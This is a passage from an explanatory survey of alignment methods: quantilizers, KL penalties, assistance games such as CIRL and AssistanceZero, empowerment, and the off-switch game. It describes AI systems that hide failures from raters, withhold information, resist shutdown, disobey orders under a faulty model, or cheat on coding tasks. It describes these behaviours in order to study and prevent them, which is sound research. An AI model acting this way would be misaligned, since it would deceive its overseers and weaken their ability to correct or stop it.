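χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy, and it grows rapidly when the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely does. Suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and χ² is 2. If *r* is 0.9, people gain at least 0.46. If *r* is 0.4, the guarantee falls to −0.52, so the policy might make them worse off. The formula doesn't cover a policy that does things the reference policy never does, because the correlation places no limit on how bad those things could be.

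Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. They used simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and a language task in which a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scores 0 in every column:

| Task | True reward, earlier method | True reward, robust method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, robust method |
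|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method greatly improved the worst case. In exchange, it gave up about a quarter of the true reward in the traffic task and about a third in the language task. In the pandemic task, it avoided a policy that was actually worse than the reference.

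All the worst cases are still negative. A system that changed nothing would score 0, so the trained policies fall short of the best solution to the method's own optimisation problem. Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble in the language task. It raised the true reward by 0.15 on the larger model's original scale, compared with 0.35 for the robust method and 0.54 for the earlier method.

The designer also has to choose *r* without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case performance. In a small tomato-watering simulation, the reference policy earned 6.0. Policies trained with *r* between 0.2 and 0.6 earned between 6.7 and 8.2, but those trained with 0.1 or 0.7 earned less than 0.2. Assuming too little correlation was therefore as harmful as assuming too much, so choosing a pessimistic value is not necessarily safe.

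### Quantilizers

A designer who can't say which reward functions are plausible may still know which actions are ordinary. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor that uses this knowledge. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The proposed system, called a quantilizer, ranks these actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by their original probabilities. It imitates the person when *q* is 1 and gets closer to maximising the proxy reward as *q* shrinks towards zero.

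Its guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let c(a) be the harm from action *a* that the proxy overlooks, and assume that this is never negative. An action with probability P(a) in the base distribution has probability P(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and zero if it is not, or something in between if it falls on the boundary. Its new probability is therefore at most P(a)/q, and

expected harm = sum of [new probability of a × c(a)] ≤ (1/q) × sum of [P(a) × c(a)]

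The sum on the right is the harm expected from ordinary behaviour. Picking from the top 10% makes the expected harm at most 10 times as large, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. If one ordinary action in a million is a disaster, a 1% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster each time it chooses, even if the proxy ranks that action first, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time.

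Since the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, a method can guarantee at most ten times the ordinary harm only if it never makes any action more than ten times as likely as usual. The quantilizer makes the highest-scoring actions exactly ten times as likely, so no other method with the same guarantee gives a better expected proxy reward.

In Gans's example of a language model with three answers, the model gives the bad answer C 2% of the time, but C has the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer would do this:

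| Fraction *q* | Chance of showing C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection helps because it gets rid of the mediocre answer B. As *q* falls further, the chance of C rises as fast as the bound allows. The guarantee doesn't identify the best value of *q*, and it is useful only if ordinary behaviour rarely causes harm that the proxy overlooks. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people writing a reward may forget some possible failures, but ought not to forget mistakes they often make themselves.

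Quantilization is a weaker defence when the base distribution comes from an AI system, because such systems sometimes cheat, as METR found. A 1% quantilizer can make a behaviour up to 100 times as common as it is in the base distribution, so if a coding model cheats 1% of the time and cheating earns the highest scores, a 1% quantilizer built on it will cheat every time.

The method also gives weaker protection when decisions are repeated. If a machine picks from the top 10% of actions ten times in a row, a disastrous sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Picking once from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans limits the factor to 10, but the machine selects far less strongly at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the overlooked harms are independent, and gives an algorithm that runs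 in reasonable time. Harms that build up over many steps, such as a gradual takeover of resources, would violate that assumption.

A quantilizer mainly gives up unusual good ideas. If only one in a billion human attempts would produce a cure for a disease, a quantilizer needs *q* to be around one in a billion to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. The same limit can make a quantilizer safer than a machine that merely aims for a good enough result. Such a machine might build a maximiser to get that result, but MIRI points out that a quantilizer probably will not if building one is rare in the base distribution.

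### Penalties for leaving a base policy

The Kullback–Leibler penalty that developers use in RLHF is a softer limit. The system maximises the expected proxy reward minus λ (lambda) times its divergence from the original model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the exact solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(proxy reward / λ)

If λ is 1, an answer that the proxy overrates by one point becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the other answers. The factor rises to 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and to about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from a flawed proxy depends on this exponential factor, so loosening the penalty can quickly become dangerous. In the three-answer example, C appears 7% of the time when λ is 0.03, and the average quality is 0.86. When λ is 0.005, C appears 69% of the time and the average quality falls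 to 0.55.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while the penalty limits only an average over all actions. This matters when the proxy's errors can be enormous. In the heavy-tailed example of catastrophic Goodhart, the policy stayed close to the original model on average but scored above 1,000 one time in a hundred, making such outputs about nine million times as common as before. A 1% quantilizer could have made them at most 100 times as common.

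*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the name Goldilocks' law to its theorem that an imperfect proxy can be useful if optimisation is limited enough. The base here is a random choice among the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or people's values. The machine maximises

pressure × expected proxy reward − divergence from that random choice

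However little information the proxy may carry, some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure then leave people better off, as long as the policies in the base sometimes differ in how good they really are.

An invented example illustrates why. Suppose the base contains 1,000 policies. The proxy is right about 500 that are worth 0.6 and 499 that are worth 0.4, but gives a score of 2 to a catastrophic policy worth −1:

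| Pressure | Chance of the catastrophic policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.503 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.490 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.408 |
| 10 | 99.95% | −1.0 |

A little pressure moves probability from the policies worth 0.4 to those worth 0.6, and this outweighs the small increase in the chance of catastrophe. With more pressure, the added risk of catastrophe outweighs the benefit. The gain at the best setting is less than 0.005, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a larger one. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy will help, or provide a way to find the right pressure.

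The paper acknowledges that limiting a machine's capabilities also limits how much good it can do, and the main attraction of very capable AI is that it might find things people would not. It suggests instead that the proxy be updated while the machine works, using people's feedback and their answers to the machine's questions. As the machine becomes less uncertain about what people want, it can safely optimise harder, whereas a fixed penalty restrains it just as much after it has learned this.

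## Assistance games: learning the objective while helping

In most of the methods described so far, the machine learns first and acts afterwards. An assistance game models a human and a machine that act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the human knows. The machine therefore has to learn what the person wants while helping.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game of that name, which is the version of the assistance game that most later work uses. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had a machine helping someone with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. In the 2016 game, the person is a player who can choose actions with the machine in mind, which gives them a reason to teach it.

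### Who knows what

The game starts by drawing a state of the world and a value of θ (theta), the numbers that fix the true reward, from a distribution both players know. The human sees θ and the machine does not. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They look for the pair of policies that maximises

E[R(s₀, h₀, m₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, m₁; θ) + …]

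where *h* is the human's action and *m* the machine's. The machine's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, although the human's reward determines its score throughout.

Assistance games avoid a problem with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, infers their reward function and adopts it as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is for the person to get coffee.

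### Turning two players into one planner

Planning is usually extremely hard when two players each know things the other does not, because each has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier than the general case because θ is the only information the players do not share.

Suppose a coordinator sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step it gives the machine an action and the human a rule, such as "make tea if you prefer tea, and wait if you prefer coffee". The game then has a single decision-maker who can't see part of the world, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem. With 100 world states and 10 candidate rewards, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states. Because the game reduces to a POMDP, the machine can forget the history and keep only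 the current world state and its probabilities for the candidate rewards.

The problem still takes a lot of computation to solve. With two candidates, the machine's belief is one number between 0 and 1, but with 1,000 candidates it is 999 numbers, and a complete plan covers every belief the machine might reach. If the human has 5 possible actions and there are 10 candidates, the coordinator also has to choose from 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million, at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a method that could solve larger games but was still far from handling the real world.

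### Why a person would teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as well as they can, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way can be a poor way to teach, even when the machine is built to assume it.

In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

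| The person makes | Value of those items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Making two staples is worth 0.02 more to the person on their own turn than making one of each, but it would lead the robot to conclude that the person clearly prefers staples. Making one of each instead gains the person 4.1 on the robot's turn. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

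The same thing happened in a simulated grid with reward spread over several areas. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game, and then the robot started from a random place and steered itself. The expert demonstration went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. An instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

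A person can also teach the robot by doing nothing. In the 2018 paper's cooking task, the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would suggest the wrong recipe. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here it helps the robot infer the intended recipe. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the game's original name to this incentive to behave informatively.

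### When a question is worth its cost

The machine, for its part, can gain by asking. In the earlier egg example, lentils were worth 5 and an omelette 7 or 1, depending on whether the eggs were free, and asking first gained the household one point on average. Questions take up people's time, though, so suppose that one costs 0.4:

| Probability that the eggs are free | Lentils | Omelette | Ask first |
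|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **5** | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | **5.6** |
| 95% | 5 | **6.7** | 6.5 |

The robot should ask if the probability is between 20% and 90%, and otherwise cook without asking. Nobody has to programme in a separate preference for asking questions. A robot that maximises the household's reward, with interruptions reducing that reward, asks when the answer is likely enough to change what it cooks.

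The robot may also do better by postponing the decision. Both dinners need a chopped onion, so it can chop one and see whether anybody gets out a cake tin. This has almost no downside, interrupts nobody, and leaves the robot able to make either meal.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved only toy versions of the game, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a version with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in the computer game Minecraft, in a space 11 blocks by 10 by 10, with ten block types including air. Only the person can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to work out the house from what the person builds. The pair gains 1 point for every correct change to a block and loses 1 point for every incorrect one.

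The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant could easily build a house from a known blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks are wrong, so it mainly learns from the rewards to leave blocks alone. A modified version, which among other changes rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant can gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

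AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible moves and concentrating on the promising ones. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, but an assistant isn't given the person's next action or the correct blocks, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For each position in the grid, the network gives a probability for every type of block. The search then uses these predictions to estimate how much reward each action would bring.

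With the simulated builder from these first tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, against 7% for the best version of PPO. The researchers then used a more lifelike simulated builder to compare AssistanceZero with assistants whose training was modelled on that of commercial ones. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's actions, much as autocomplete predicts text. The fine-tuned assistant also learned to copy an expert human assistant.

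| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants, without being told which assistant was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human player 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero would dig out a foundation once someone had outlined it, and if a player removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

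This is good evidence that machines can play assistance games with enormous numbers of possible goals, but weaker evidence that this approach beats the usual training methods. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practised extensively in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The assistant could not ask questions in words, so the experiment tested inference from actions but not from conversation.

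### Algorithms with guarantees

AssistanceZero works well in practice but comes with no proof that it finds a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simpler game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the person knows what they currently want and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

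Assistance games are hard to solve because the person and the assistant have to agree on conventions, such as which gesture means which request. With 10 possible wants, 10 human actions and 10 responses, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through them. An assistant's policy is a list with one response for each thing the person might do. The person uses whichever entry suits them that round, so a new entry adds less when the list already has many useful ones. Fast algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

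Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is at least 63% of what the best fixed conventions would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt. The average shortfall from the 63% level shrinks roughly as 1/T^¼ over *T* rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code from the start, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes only four times as many.

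The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, one that changes conventions rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after each round. A household robot sees only what people do and say about dinner, so it would still have to infer what they value.

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, drop that last assumption. Their helper sees the other player's actions but not the cost that both are trying to reduce, and it doesn't try to work out the cost function. They proved that repeated interaction still leads to optimal policies if the slope of the cost changes gradually and is zero only where the cost is lowest. They tested the method with people and with a learning program that balances a pole on a cart. The conditions fit steering and balancing, where small adjustments have small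 effects, better than a choice between distinct options, such as lentils and an omelette. Because the helper never estimates the objective, it has no estimate to use when the task changes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games that a robot can solve exactly while helping. In their game, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will complete either a squat shape or a tall one. The squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

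Say the robot starts with a 20% belief in the squat shape, and the person places a block at the side. Someone building the squat shape would have to do that, while someone building the tall one would do it half the time. The robot's belief in the squat shape therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape. A person who wants the squat shape cannot get it, no matter how rational the robot assumes they are. The same is true whenever the robot initially gives the squat shape a probability below one third.

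Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot also models how a person would act if they knew that a robot was drawing conclusions from their actions. Such a person would put the first block on top if they wanted the tall shape, because that move leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the squat shape. The robot therefore correctly identifies either shape after one move.

They proved that a single round of this reasoning is optimal if every goal has its own signal and the person can send it without giving anything up. The block game meets the second condition because both moves are correct steps towards the tall shape. The paperclip example does not, since the person had to give up 0.02 to be clear. When both conditions hold, the calculation takes about as long as planning with a known goal.

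### Increasing what a person can do

Another approach leaves out the reward and aims to give people more control over what happens next. Its usual measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state that follows. When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, and an assistant that unlocks a door to eight more raises it to 4 bits.

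*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often guess the programmer's intention and so write a long block of code that goes wrong halfway. A programmer typing something predictable has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

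To create training examples, Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in programs people had written. They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, multiplying them in turn gives 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.15, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to stop after the third word.

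In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method needs no ratings or questions, which Ellis and colleagues count as an advantage because questions interrupt people's work. Instead of asking, the assistant pauses and learns from what the programmer types.

Empowerment is still a proxy for what people want, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then go to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would try to stop them from having the child. Much of what people value involves such commitments, so the method suits tools for a limited task better than an adviser on how to live. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*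 (2025) adds that an assistant that helps one person can reduce the control of someone else nearby, even in very simple environments.

### Comparison with RLHF

RLHF is a special case of an assistance game in which the person's only actions are comparisons. Standard RLHF also separates learning from acting, and treats the person as a source of ratings outside the task.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages questions, because raters usually judge one response at a time. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A confident guess fully satisfies half the people who make the request, while a clarifying question satisfies nobody yet. The guess therefore looks better when judged alone, even though asking is better over the whole conversation unless answering the question is a great nuisance.

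Deployed assistants do sometimes ask questions before they start, and coding agents may check the plan for a long task with the user. But the argument is about incentives, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure how often commercial systems ask or whether they ask at the right moments. Developers could also correct much of the problem within RLHF by having people rate whole conversations. An assistance game would still differ because the system would keep track of its uncertainty about the current user's goal.

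### Does a shared reward remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, since the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on what the person thinks of its work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain how RLHF creates such incentives by rewarding whatever looks good to the raters, as with the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball. For example, suppose an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If raters assume that no message means no error, the assistant learns to hide failures. Lang and colleagues proved that when such training leads to worse behaviour than the best available, the system makes its results look better than they are, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both.

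Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, put a similar assistant into an assistance game. The assistant's installation succeeds half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed, and not running the experiment is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches the log on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. More generally, Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything if the person also plays optimally.

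They then found three situations in which an assistant with exactly the right goals does interfere with what people see. Some of these are harmless. An assistant that knows which versions of a program will work on a computer may remove the others from the list, which helps the person more than the full list would. If it can send messages, it can tell the person which versions work instead.

A second case looks much more like lying. A person is choosing between two computers that differ only slightly. The assistant will have to choose for them later, so it tries to learn whether they prefer machines built for graphics processing. It makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which they pick. This is the assistant's best strategy if the person takes whatever looks best. It is unnecessary if both sides can communicate freely, although in practice messages take time and people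 misunderstand them.

The third reason is human error. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, leaving the reader to value that setting at 4 on average. For a noisily rational person with β = 1, the average reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The person makes more mistakes when they learn that the difference is small, so the assistant withholds the manual. In simulations with five products, an assistant helping someone who chose almost at random did best by hiding as many products as it could, in effect making the choice itself.

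Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Real users rarely know the policy. The third case is also worrying because an assistant that underestimates people's competence would have a reason to keep information from them for their own good.

The claim that the incentive to deceive disappears also assumes that training uses the true reward. In Minecraft it could, because a program compared the house with the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating users with one model and having another judge whether the task was completed, or checking code against tests that the user can't see. An assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user, but it would still gain by fooling the judge. That may be an improvement, since the judge knows the task and can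 be as capable as the assistant, but the judge's score is still a proxy for the true reward.

### The machine needs a model of the person

All these results depend on how well the machine predicts what people do. The solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody can programme the human half. The block game shows what may go wrong. The table gives the chance that the robot's next block is correct, if people want the squat shape 20% of the time:

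| | The person builds without thinking of the robot | The person chooses moves that are clear to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot expects no teaching** | 80% | 80% |
| **Robot expects teaching** | 60% | 100% |

The more sophisticated robot performs perfectly with a partner who signals. With a partner who doesn't, it does worse than the simple robot because it mistakes a block at the side for a message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the sophisticated robot still gives people more control, whether or not its model is accurate, since anyone who learns the convention can get either shape. That is a fair defence for someone who uses the robot every day, but less so for a first-time user.

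Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. This table covers three of them, with a measure of how much real players' actions surprised each model (lower is better):

| Model of the builder | Surprise | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Imitation of real players | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
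| Real players | – | 80% |

The noisily rational builder, which follows the assumption behind most reward inference, built much too fast and predicted people's actions least accurately. Assistants trained with purely reward-based builders like it also did worst when paired with other models. Pure imitation predicted individual actions well but accumulated small errors and built too slowly. The combination came close to people on both measures and was used to train the assistant for the human study.

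The imitation data came from five people playing 18 sessions. That was enough for small houses, where every goal is a fixed arrangement of blocks and nobody talks. A general assistant would need a model of how people hint at, misdescribe and revise goals of almost any kind, including goals they work out only during the conversation.

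## Deferring to human correction

A machine in an assistance game has a reason to learn from people, but it may not have a reason to let them stop it. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can do little towards its objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine only has to understand its situation well enough to recognise the off switch as an obstacle, so it can resist without a survival instinct. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a general version of this result. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the outcomes where its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

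*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed reward uncertainty as a way to get a machine to accept human correction. A machine that aims to satisfy a person's preferences, and represents the person as understanding them better than it does, may let the person decide.

### The off-switch game

The game is an assistance game with a single decision. A machine is considering an action whose value to a human is U, and it has a probability distribution over U. It has three options:

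- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human, who knows U, then either lets the action go ahead or switches the machine off.

Russell illustrates the game with an AI assistant called Rob, which is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for her, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that it is bad, in which case it is worth −20 on average. If Alice is a perfect judge, she approves the good bookings and rejects the bad ones:

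| Rob's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Book without asking | 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 |
| Let Alice decide | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this works for any belief. If the human always chooses what is best for them, then

gain from deferring = the smaller of P(U > 0) × average benefit and P(U < 0) × average harm

The gain from deferring is its advantage over the better of the other two options. In the example, the two products are 18 and 8, so deferring gains 8, the expected harm that Alice prevents by rejecting bad hotels. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

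Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information. In the earlier egg example, asking was worth a point to the household because the answer could change what the robot cooked. More generally, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Rob learns from Alice's decision whether U is above or below zero.

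This works only if Alice's decision to press the switch depends on U. If a power cut stopped Rob 40% of the time at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once. Alice also stops Rob 40% of the time, but in exactly the cases where the booking would harm her.

### Human mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

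Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, however much is at stake. She then approves a good hotel with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e

| Alice's error rate | Value of deferring | Rob's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | Defer |
| 10% | 15.4 | Defer |
| 30% | 10.2 | Defer |
| 35% | 8.9 | Book without asking |
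| 50% | 5 | Book without asking |

Rob stops deferring when the error rate passes 8/26, or about 31%.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief Rob might hold and any pattern of errors Alice might make. In their version, Alice can be better at recognising good hotels than bad ones. If she never rejects a good hotel, deferring is at least as good as booking, however many bad ones she approves, because at worst she approves everything and Rob gets the same 10 as if it hadn't asked. Only mistaken refusals can make asking worse than booking. If those are her only mistakes, Rob should defer as long as she rejects fewer than 44% of good hotels.

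People also tend to make more mistakes when little is at stake. If Alice follows the noisy choice rule with β at 0.1, she errs about 14% of the time, mostly over hotels whose value is close to zero. Deferring is then worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same error rate were spread evenly over all hotels.

### Why designers can't just add uncertainty

The more uncertain a machine is, the stronger its incentive to defer, so a designer could make it defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The robot was most useful to the customer when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give. Uncertainty beyond that level made it more likely to defer but less useful.

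A machine that discounts good evidence makes worse proposals. If Alice has mentioned that she likes quiet hotels and Rob gives this little weight, he will be more willing to wait for her approval, but also more likely to propose a hotel beside a motorway. She can reject it, but she still has nowhere to stay. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

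The game also leaves out the nuisance of interrupting people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the main result requires human feedback to be free. In the hotel example, Rob would still ask if the nuisance of a question were less than 8. But suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and +90, so it is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking without asking is then worth 40, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so any nuisance greater than 0.5 would outweigh the benefit of asking.

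### Disobedience that helps, and disobedience that doesn't

If people make mistakes, a machine that always obeys them will repeat those mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round, learns about the person's preferences from the orders, and may do something else instead. They proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well, on average, as a blindly obedient one in every round. It does better overall unless the person is perfectly rational, but only by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows an order only when that is the best action available. An erratic person gains most from such a robot in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are noisier evidence.

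That argument for disobedience holds only if the robot's model is right. Suppose Rob describes hotels by price and distance from the centre, and cannot represent noise. It offers Alice a cheap central hotel, an expensive remote one, and a third exactly halfway between them on both measures. Alice orders Rob to book the third because it is quiet. Whatever weights Rob puts on price and distance, the third hotel's score is the average of the other two, so it can never score higher than both. Rob concludes that Alice has made a mistake, and it books a different hotel.

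Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient robots. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

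They also proposed a test that a robot could run on itself. After a single order, a robot that uses maximum likelihood adopts a reward function under which that order is the best choice, if such a function is available to it. It should therefore almost always agree with the first order it receives. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this method did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

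### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when the fault lies in the program that is supposed to do the learning. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action that is worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. The machine knows the odds, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be:

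| Case | Probability | True value of the risky action | Value according to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action harmless, program correct | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action harmful, program correct | 45% | −50 | −50 |
| Risky action harmless, sign error | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action harmful, sign error | 5% | −50 | 54 |

A machine with the sign error is still uncertain and treats the human's orders as evidence. But it can only use them to decide whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe action, so it takes the risky action whatever it is told. The last row contributes −2.5 to the average outcome, and nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

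Giving the human a chance to order a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey that order either. Hard-coding the machine to shut down on command does help. The human can then order the safe action first, and a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. A correct machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

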